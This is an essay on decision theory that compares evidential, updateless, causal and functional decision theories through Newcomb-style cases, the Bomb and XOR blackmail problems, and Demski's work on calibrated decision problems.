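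MacAskill doesn't deny that it can be good to be the kind of agent that takes Left. He suggests applying expected utility separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we want to assess. The best disposition may then lead an agent to act irrationally. Someone who holds this view can agree with the updateless agent's calculation for Bomb and still say the agent should pay the $100 when it sees the bomb.

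### Judging the policy

Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill's essay, argues that the prior is the right standard here. A decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and we should judge agents by how well they do across everything that account allows. Because the predictor in Bomb has an error rate, seeing the bomb is one of several possible outcomes, and an extremely rare one for an agent that takes Left. Taking Left is optimal by the probabilities MacAskill used to set up the case.

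MacAskill had seen an earlier version of this argument and thought it proved too much. Suppose someone used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He says they should choose avocado if they judge by their prior, which is absurd. A convincing reply is that the best policy by the prior is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to like, so an updateless agent chooses hummus. An agent that updates makes the same choice, because nobody fills the sandwiches according to a prediction.

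But Demski's argument doesn't answer the objection about Bomb. EDT and CDT agents don't need to know how they came to be in front of the bomb, because without the predictor they would still face the same choice between burning and paying $100. An updateless agent's choice depends on the predictor. Demski's standard explains why the history matters to someone assessing policies, but a critic can still ask why it should matter to someone who can see the bomb.

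A comparison with ransomware makes the updateless choice look less strange. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. The company can pay and recover the data, or refuse and suffer a large loss. If the company refuses, the extortionist has wasted its effort and risked attention from the police, so it attacks only companies that it predicts will pay. A company that always refuses will almost never suffer an attack. Once in a trillion trillion times, the extortionist wrongly predicts that such a company will pay, and the company refuses and loses its data.

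The payoffs have the same structure as in Bomb. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left with the bomb inside. The only addition is that the extortionist has a motive, because it loses something when a company refuses. On this reading, a company that refuses accepts a rare disaster in exchange for a policy that succeeds in every other case.

This comparison supports taking Left only for someone who would refuse a ransom even if there could never be another extortion attempt. Many people would refuse to pay to discourage future attacks or to protect other companies. Neither reason applies in Bomb, where the agent is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

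Game theory doesn't clearly favour the defender either. A company's threat to refuse looks like the shop's threat to sell at a loss. Once the extortionist has encrypted the data, paying is better for the company, so a sequentially rational company pays. Van Damme calls it irrational to expect a rational player to carry out an irrational action. A defender can answer that the extortionist is predicting this company rather than relying on a general theory of what rational players do, so the threat is believable if the company really would refuse. But the two sides still disagree about whether a rational company would refuse.

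## Do these cases show incoherence?

Critics could call updateless EDT incoherent for three reasons, which need separate answers. They could object that it relies on probabilities nobody has defined, that its plans conflict with what is best once the agent has looked, or that an agent who observes something its own policy rules out isn't in a genuine decision problem.

### Conditioning on a policy the agent does not have

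An updateless EDT agent never conditions on a ruled-out observation, but it does condition on policies. If it is certain that it does not have a particular policy, conditioning on that policy means dividing by zero. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) says that an important argument for CDT is that EDT can involve conditioning on the impossible. This argument also applies to updateless EDT if the agent knows its own policy.

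The difficulty is greater for a deterministic agent that knows its own code. Its decision function's output for "full" is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares lack a definition of conditional probability for false statements of this kind.

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* has since filled part of the gap. An agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it may take it, like the EDT agent that takes $1 rather than $100. Taylor noticed that this certainty is very unstable, because an agent that gives any probability to taking the $10 values that choice correctly. Taylor therefore gives every action a small probability in the agent's beliefs, and defines the value of an action the agent never takes as the limit of its value as that probability shrinks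 to zero. Taylor proves that such beliefs can be accurate about an agent that relies on them, and that the agent takes the $10. But the proof covers only finite collections of programs that always halt, and it leaves open how to combine the method with *logical uncertainty*, the uncertainty of a reasoner that hasn't worked out everything that follows from what it knows.

With a perfect predictor, a limit of this kind helps updateless EDT more than EDT. Suppose the agent gives each of the four policies at least some minimum probability, which shrinks toward zero. Always two-boxing is worth $1,000 at every step and therefore in the limit. But the agent never sees a full box and takes both at any step, so EDT's value for that combination stays undefined.

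The agent's small doubt has to be about which policy it has, and the prediction has to vary with that policy. If the agent could imagine two-boxing only as a slip that the predictor failed to foresee, two-boxing when the box is full would seem to be worth $1,001,000. A perfect predictor foresees every slip, but an agent facing a fallible predictor could make this mistake.

A general definition of probability conditional on false statements about one's own function would answer this charge, provided it agreed with ordinary conditional probability wherever the latter is defined. Updateless agents don't need this definition if they choose before they know their policy, as do the agents Demski and colleagues describe. That seems a fair picture of deliberation. The charge therefore points to mathematics that is unfinished for agents that know themselves completely, which is less serious than a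 contradiction in the theory.

### When the plan and the act disagree

With a 1% error rate, the conformist policy has the highest expected payoff under the agent's prior. But once the agent sees the million, following this policy and leaving the thousand is worth $1,000 less than taking both boxes.

An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if it prefers one plan beforehand and later prefers to abandon it, even though nothing has happened that the plan didn't cover. This requires the agent to rank its options twice, by standards that can disagree, as an EDT agent does. Before looking, it would pay to bind itself to leaving the thousand, but after looking it wants to take the thousand. An updateless EDT agent ranks policies by the same prior at both times, so its ranking doesn't change. It can calculate that taking both boxes would now bring $1,000 more, but it doesn't choose by that calculation.

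When the predictor is perfect, there may be no conflict. If two-boxing in front of a full box has no defined expected utility, the plan doesn't prescribe an act that is worse than the alternative. To find a conflict, a critic first has to extend the probabilities, for example by treating conditional probability as primitive.

Another test of coherence is whether an agent would accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Updateless EDT passes a simple version of this test, in which the agent can refuse every bet. Refusing them all has an expected utility of zero, while any policy that guarantees a loss has a negative expected utility. An updateless EDT agent compares whole policies, so it will never choose one that guarantees a loss.

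Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* constructs a Dutch book against CDT. It notes that CDT and EDT are both dynamically inconsistent, but that only CDT is vulnerable to these bets. Conitzer's bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem show that EDT can be Dutch-booked too. Demski is unsure how persuasive such arguments should be.

Dynamic inconsistency may not show that EDT is incoherent either. The philosopher Samuel Fullhart argues that a theory can be internally consistent and able to guide action even if it is self-defeating, meaning that following it leads to avoidable outcomes that are bad by its own aims. On that view, the fact that EDT agents end up poor in Transparent Newcomb is a drawback of EDT but doesn't make it contradictory.

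Updateless agents avoid this inconsistency by giving up the usual connection between belief and choice. Normally, an agent that knows the outcome of each action can choose on that basis alone. An updateless agent must also consult the probabilities it held earlier and give weight to outcomes it now knows did not occur. As a result, it forgoes $1,000 when the box is full, and it dies in Bomb.

*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes an objection of this kind. In it, Nate Soares, who developed FDT at MIRI with Yudkowsky, answers an anonymous correspondent. The correspondent grants that FDT is the best algorithm to have beforehand, but argues that an agent that cares about its own life from now on should do whatever is best for it given what it has learned.

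Soares accepts that a CDT agent could commit to acting like an FDT agent in all problems that begin in its future, but it would still be vulnerable to blackmail that began in its past. Suppose a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy computer system and can release a virus that would cost the researcher and the system $150 million each. Only a payment of $100 million will deactivate the virus, and the researcher releases it only if confident that the system will pay. The system can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. An FDT system refuses to pay, whereas a CDT system pays even though it could have committed itself to refusing, because it doesn't believe that changing itself now can affect a prediction based on its old code.

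Soares concedes that no argument would move a true CDT agent here, because CDT is internally consistent. The example can persuade only people who haven't settled on a theory. The same goes for the dispute between EDT and updateless EDT. Each theory gives the agent one instruction at a time, so a proof of consistency won't decide between them. Settling the dispute would take a reason, acceptable to both sides, for basing the choice on either the prior or the agent's current beliefs. Agents who choose by the prior win more on average, but Schwarz doesn't accept average winnings as the measure of a choice made after seeing the box.

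### Branches that cannot happen

If the predictor is perfect, an agent that always one-boxes can never see an empty box, so it isn't clear that a story in which the agent sees one is a decision problem. Soares's correspondent suspects that many problems with perfect predictors are internally inconsistent, which would make any theory's recommendations in them irrelevant.

Soares replies that every decision problem has inconsistent branches. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take only one of its options, and a complete enough description of the world contradicts all the others. The agent still has to consider the others to choose. Programmers write an algorithm that compares options and returns the best one precisely so that returning a worse one would be contradictory. An agent's reasoning about something impossible therefore doesn't show that its problem is unfair or badly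 defined. Soares thinks the real dispute is over *which* impossibilities an agent should imagine.

The essay illustrates this with a case called XOR blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and the agent will not pay.

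| Response to the letter | If there are termites | If there are no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. An updateless EDT agent compares the two rows. If the chance of termites is 1% under either policy, it loses an average of $10,990 with a policy of paying and $10,000 with a policy of refusing, so it refuses. Its policy affects when the letter arrives but not whether there are termites.

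An agent that refuses to pay will never receive the letter in a house without termites. But the predictor has to imagine that situation to forecast the agent's response. Because the agent would refuse there, no letter arrives. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Ben Levinstein, Soares's co-author on a related paper, compares this to how game theorists reason about a point in a game that rational players would never reach.

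The word "bad" in the essay's title matters in Transparent Newcomb. An agent that always two-boxes also makes an outcome inconsistent, but that outcome is finding a million dollars. Ruling out an observation helps an agent only if the outcome it rules out is worse for the agent than what happens instead.

Soares applies the same idea to the agent that takes $100 instead of $1 only when a cosmic ray strikes its brain. An EDT agent that believes this about itself takes the $1, so the belief is true. A CDT or FDT agent would take the $100 anyway, making the belief false, so it can't face the problem as described. Updateless EDT doesn't automatically share this advantage, because the case has no observation to ignore. An updateless EDT agent could still take the $1 if its only doubt about its policy is that a cosmic ray might strike.

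### Decision problems as functions

Demski's *Coherent Care*, which draws mainly on Soares's essay, offers a way to check whether a story is a decision problem. It starts from the common conception of a decision problem as an agent's current beliefs, values and available actions. Demski calls this a *decision-point*. An adviser can work with a decision-point without asking how the agent got there. On this conception, a one-boxer in front of an empty box has a good decision problem, provided its beliefs obey the laws of probability.

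Demski prefers a conception suited to designing an agent. A *decision procedure* is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action. A *decision problem* is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world (a record of what happened), possibly with some randomness. The problem can call the procedure on one or more decision-points, but it can't read the procedure's code. Some of these decision-points may describe situations that don't occur in the resulting world.

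Transparent Newcomb with Drescher's rule is a decision problem in this sense because, like the world program in Dai's theory, it leads to a world for each of the four policies. The simple rule, on which a perfect predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, does not give a decision problem, because no world fits its description if the agent is a rebel. So we can settle whether each version of the problem is inconsistent by stating the predictor's rule and checking whether every policy leads to a world.

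The test also shows that, with Drescher's rule and a perfect predictor, a one-boxer's decision on seeing an empty box is not part of any run of the problem. The problem never calls this agent's procedure on "empty", even to make the prediction. If the predictor instead tests the response to an empty box, the problem does call the procedure on "empty". *Coherent Care* states Drescher's rule but says that an updateless agent would leave the small box even if the large one were empty. That claim doesn't follow from the rule, though the essay's definitions don't depend on the claim.

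### Accurate beliefs about the problem

Demski thinks it is unfair to describe a problem incorrectly to an agent and then blame the agent for choosing badly. Demski therefore asks whether a problem is *calibrated* for a procedure, meaning that the beliefs the problem gives the agent are accurate when that procedure is running, and proposes two definitions of calibration.

*Observation calibration* assumes that each call to the procedure comes with an observation and that the agent remembers nothing from earlier calls. The agent's beliefs must match the true probabilities of the possible worlds given that observation, and its utility estimates must be accurate. The requirement doesn't apply to observations with probability zero.

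Transparent Newcomb can meet this requirement for any procedure. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, for example, an agent that always two-boxes sees a full box 1% of the time. In those cases the box is full and the agent takes both boxes, so it is possible to give the agent exactly those beliefs.

The smoking lesion is different. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Cancer strikes 99% of those with the lesion and 1% of those without it. The cancer rate among smokers is then

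0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2%.

A CDT agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so its own chance of cancer is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50%.

The agent is wrong if it believes that the figure for smokers applies to it. An EDT agent that always refrains makes the same mistake if it applies the figure for non-smokers to itself, because their cancer rate is 10.8% but its own chance is also 50%. Demski concludes that a CDT agent that knows how it chooses must either disbelieve the statistics or deny that they apply to it.

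Calibration concerns whether the agent's beliefs turn out to be true when its procedure runs, so the number of actions that remain possible doesn't matter. It is possible to have the opposite intuition, because the correlation between smoking and cancer is imperfect and a person with the lesion can still refrain, while a perfect predictor leaves only one possible action in front of a full box.

With a perfect predictor, Transparent Newcomb meets the requirement only because of the exception for observations with probability zero. To forecast what an always-two-boxing agent would do, the predictor runs the agent's procedure with the belief that the large box is full, although the box is empty in every world this agent produces. Anyone who thinks agents shouldn't have to respond to ruled-out observations can reject the exception, so the definition doesn't refute their view. If the predictor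 sometimes errs and fills the box for two-boxers, the exception isn't needed.

*Subjective-state calibration* is stricter. It requires the agent's confidence in a belief to match how often that belief is true across all the occasions on which the problem gives it the belief, including those inside a prediction. Under this standard, the agent can believe only that the box *appears* full, and it must be right about how often such appearances are accurate.

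Take again the predictor that always shows its one model a full box and fills the real box wrongly 1% of the time. If every occasion counts equally, an agent that two-boxes on full and now seems to see a full box should give the real box this probability of being full:

(0.01 + 0.01) / 1.01 ≈ 2%

For an agent that one-boxes on full, the probability is

(0.99 + 0.99) / 1.99 ≈ 99.5%.

This brings back the simulation view, on which even an agent that updates can have a reason to one-box. It also brings back the question of how to count occasions. If the predictor ran the same model nine more times and ignored the results, the two-boxer's 2% would fall to about 1.1%, even though the money would be the same. Demski considers it a disadvantage that the definition requires an answer to this question. *CDT=EDT=UDT* suggests that the right way to count may depend on whether the agent follows CDT or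 EDT, although a later correction withdraws the claim that either combination of decision theory and counting method is equivalent to Dai's original theory.

Demski favours observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, while allowing that the two definitions may turn out to be equally general.

### Why calibration troubles EDT

An agent with calibrated beliefs is also right about its own actions. If it always one-boxes when it sees a full box, it assigns probability zero to two-boxing in that situation, so EDT cannot give two-boxing a value there, whatever the predictor's error rate.

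Demski considers three repairs:

- The agent could simply never take an action of probability zero. But whoever sets up the problem could then make it do anything by giving it the right beliefs about itself, which Demski considers a real defect.
- The agent's hand could tremble, so that it takes every action with at least a small probability. Demski likes this option because it resembles learning, where an agent's estimates become accurate through experience.
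- The calibration requirement could leave out the agent's beliefs about its own actions. The agent would still need accurate probabilities conditional on each action.

None of these fixes assigns a value to two-boxing in front of a full box when the predictor is perfect. A perfect predictor foresees the trembles, and there is no true probability for the agent's conditional beliefs to match. The fixes help when the predictor is fallible. In that case, an EDT agent that trembles takes both boxes on seeing the million.

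Demski quotes David Lewis's objection to demanding this much self-knowledge. Lewis granted that a fully rational agent might never face a Newcomb problem, but thought decision theory should also cover what is rational for an agent that doesn't fully know itself. Demski answers that designers don't introduce flaws on purpose, and that even agents that can't inspect their own beliefs should learn from experience how they behave. That answer suits designing agents better than advising people, who often have to choose before they have learned much about themselves. Demski also admits that calibration is unrealistic, since agents can be deeply mistaken and learning doesn't always correct them, but would give it up only for more realistic guarantees about what an agent can learn.

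### Whether acts and policies are separate questions

On a conciliatory view, EDT and updateless EDT don't disagree, because EDT ranks *acts* given what the agent knows and updateless EDT ranks *policies*. Demski attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations, and finds a similar one in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where MacAskill says that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

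The conciliatory view removes any appearance of contradiction, but it isn't neutral about what to do. An agent in front of a full box must either take the thousand or leave it. Updateless EDT recommends leaving it now, which is a claim about an act. If the policy question has no bearing on that choice, the conciliatory view implies that EDT is right about the act.

Demski gives two arguments against the conciliatory view. One treats a decision problem as a function. If we judge procedures by their average performance on calibrated problems, one-boxing is better in Transparent Newcomb and no separate question about the act remains. Demski presents this conclusion as conditional on accepting that standard, and a conciliator can accept the standard for procedures but deny that it applies to acts.

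The other argument starts from Demski's description of an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose. Good advice should serve the purposes of the agent that receives it, so it shouldn't set one of the agent's decisions against another. In Soares's example, someone who has resolved to diet could break the diet today and rely on their future selves to keep it, but those selves will reason in much the same way. Keeping the resolution is like cooperating with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma. The analogy is imperfect because breaking a diet also has ordinary causal effects on later habits, and these may be reason enough to keep it.

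The ban on infighting does not easily support one-boxing. Demski suggests that a procedure involves conflict if another procedure would be better for at least one of the agent's decision-points and no worse for the rest. Suppose the predictor has a 1% error rate and procedures are evaluated at each decision-point by the agent's updated beliefs there. An agent that sees a full box can get at most $1,001,000, and one that sees an empty box can get at most $1,000. Two-boxing yields the maximum in each case, so always two-boxing is best for both decision-points, and they conflict only with the prior, which isn't one of them.

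Demski doesn't consider this definition final, and sketches an alternative that makes room for updating. On this approach, an agent can be uncertain about what it should care about, and some facts about the world may bear on that. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent may refuse to pay because it cares only about money in the real world, and seeing how the coin landed helps it learn which world is real. The agent updates completely if every fact matters in this way, and is fully updateless if it has no uncertainty about what it cares about. So what the agent cares about might settle the dispute between acts and policies, and Demski's appeal to shared purpose leaves both answers open.

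### Where the prior comes from

Demski admits that updateless theories have a drawback that EDT and CDT don't. Each problem that meets observation calibration has an optimal updateless procedure, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. The problem specifies only what the agent should believe after its observation, and an updateless agent also needs a prior, which has to come from somewhere else.

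Counterfactual mugging shows why an agent's current beliefs aren't enough to choose a policy. An agent that would pay loses $100 on heads and gains $10,000 on tails, so paying is the better policy if the prior probability of tails is above 100/10,100, or about 1%. Suppose one agent started with a 50% probability of tails and another with 0.1%. Once both have seen heads, they agree about how the coin landed, yet by their own priors the first should pay and the second should refuse. Similarly, an agent can know that a box is full without knowing how likely a full box was under each policy.

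Demski suggests that the agent could store its prior alongside its current beliefs. That would preserve the original probabilities, but it wouldn't show which prior the agent should have started with. Demski considers this one of the main philosophical questions for updateless theories and asks, for example, which mathematical truths the prior should already include. If those truths include what the agent's own decision function returns, the agent again has to condition on a policy it knows it doesn't have.
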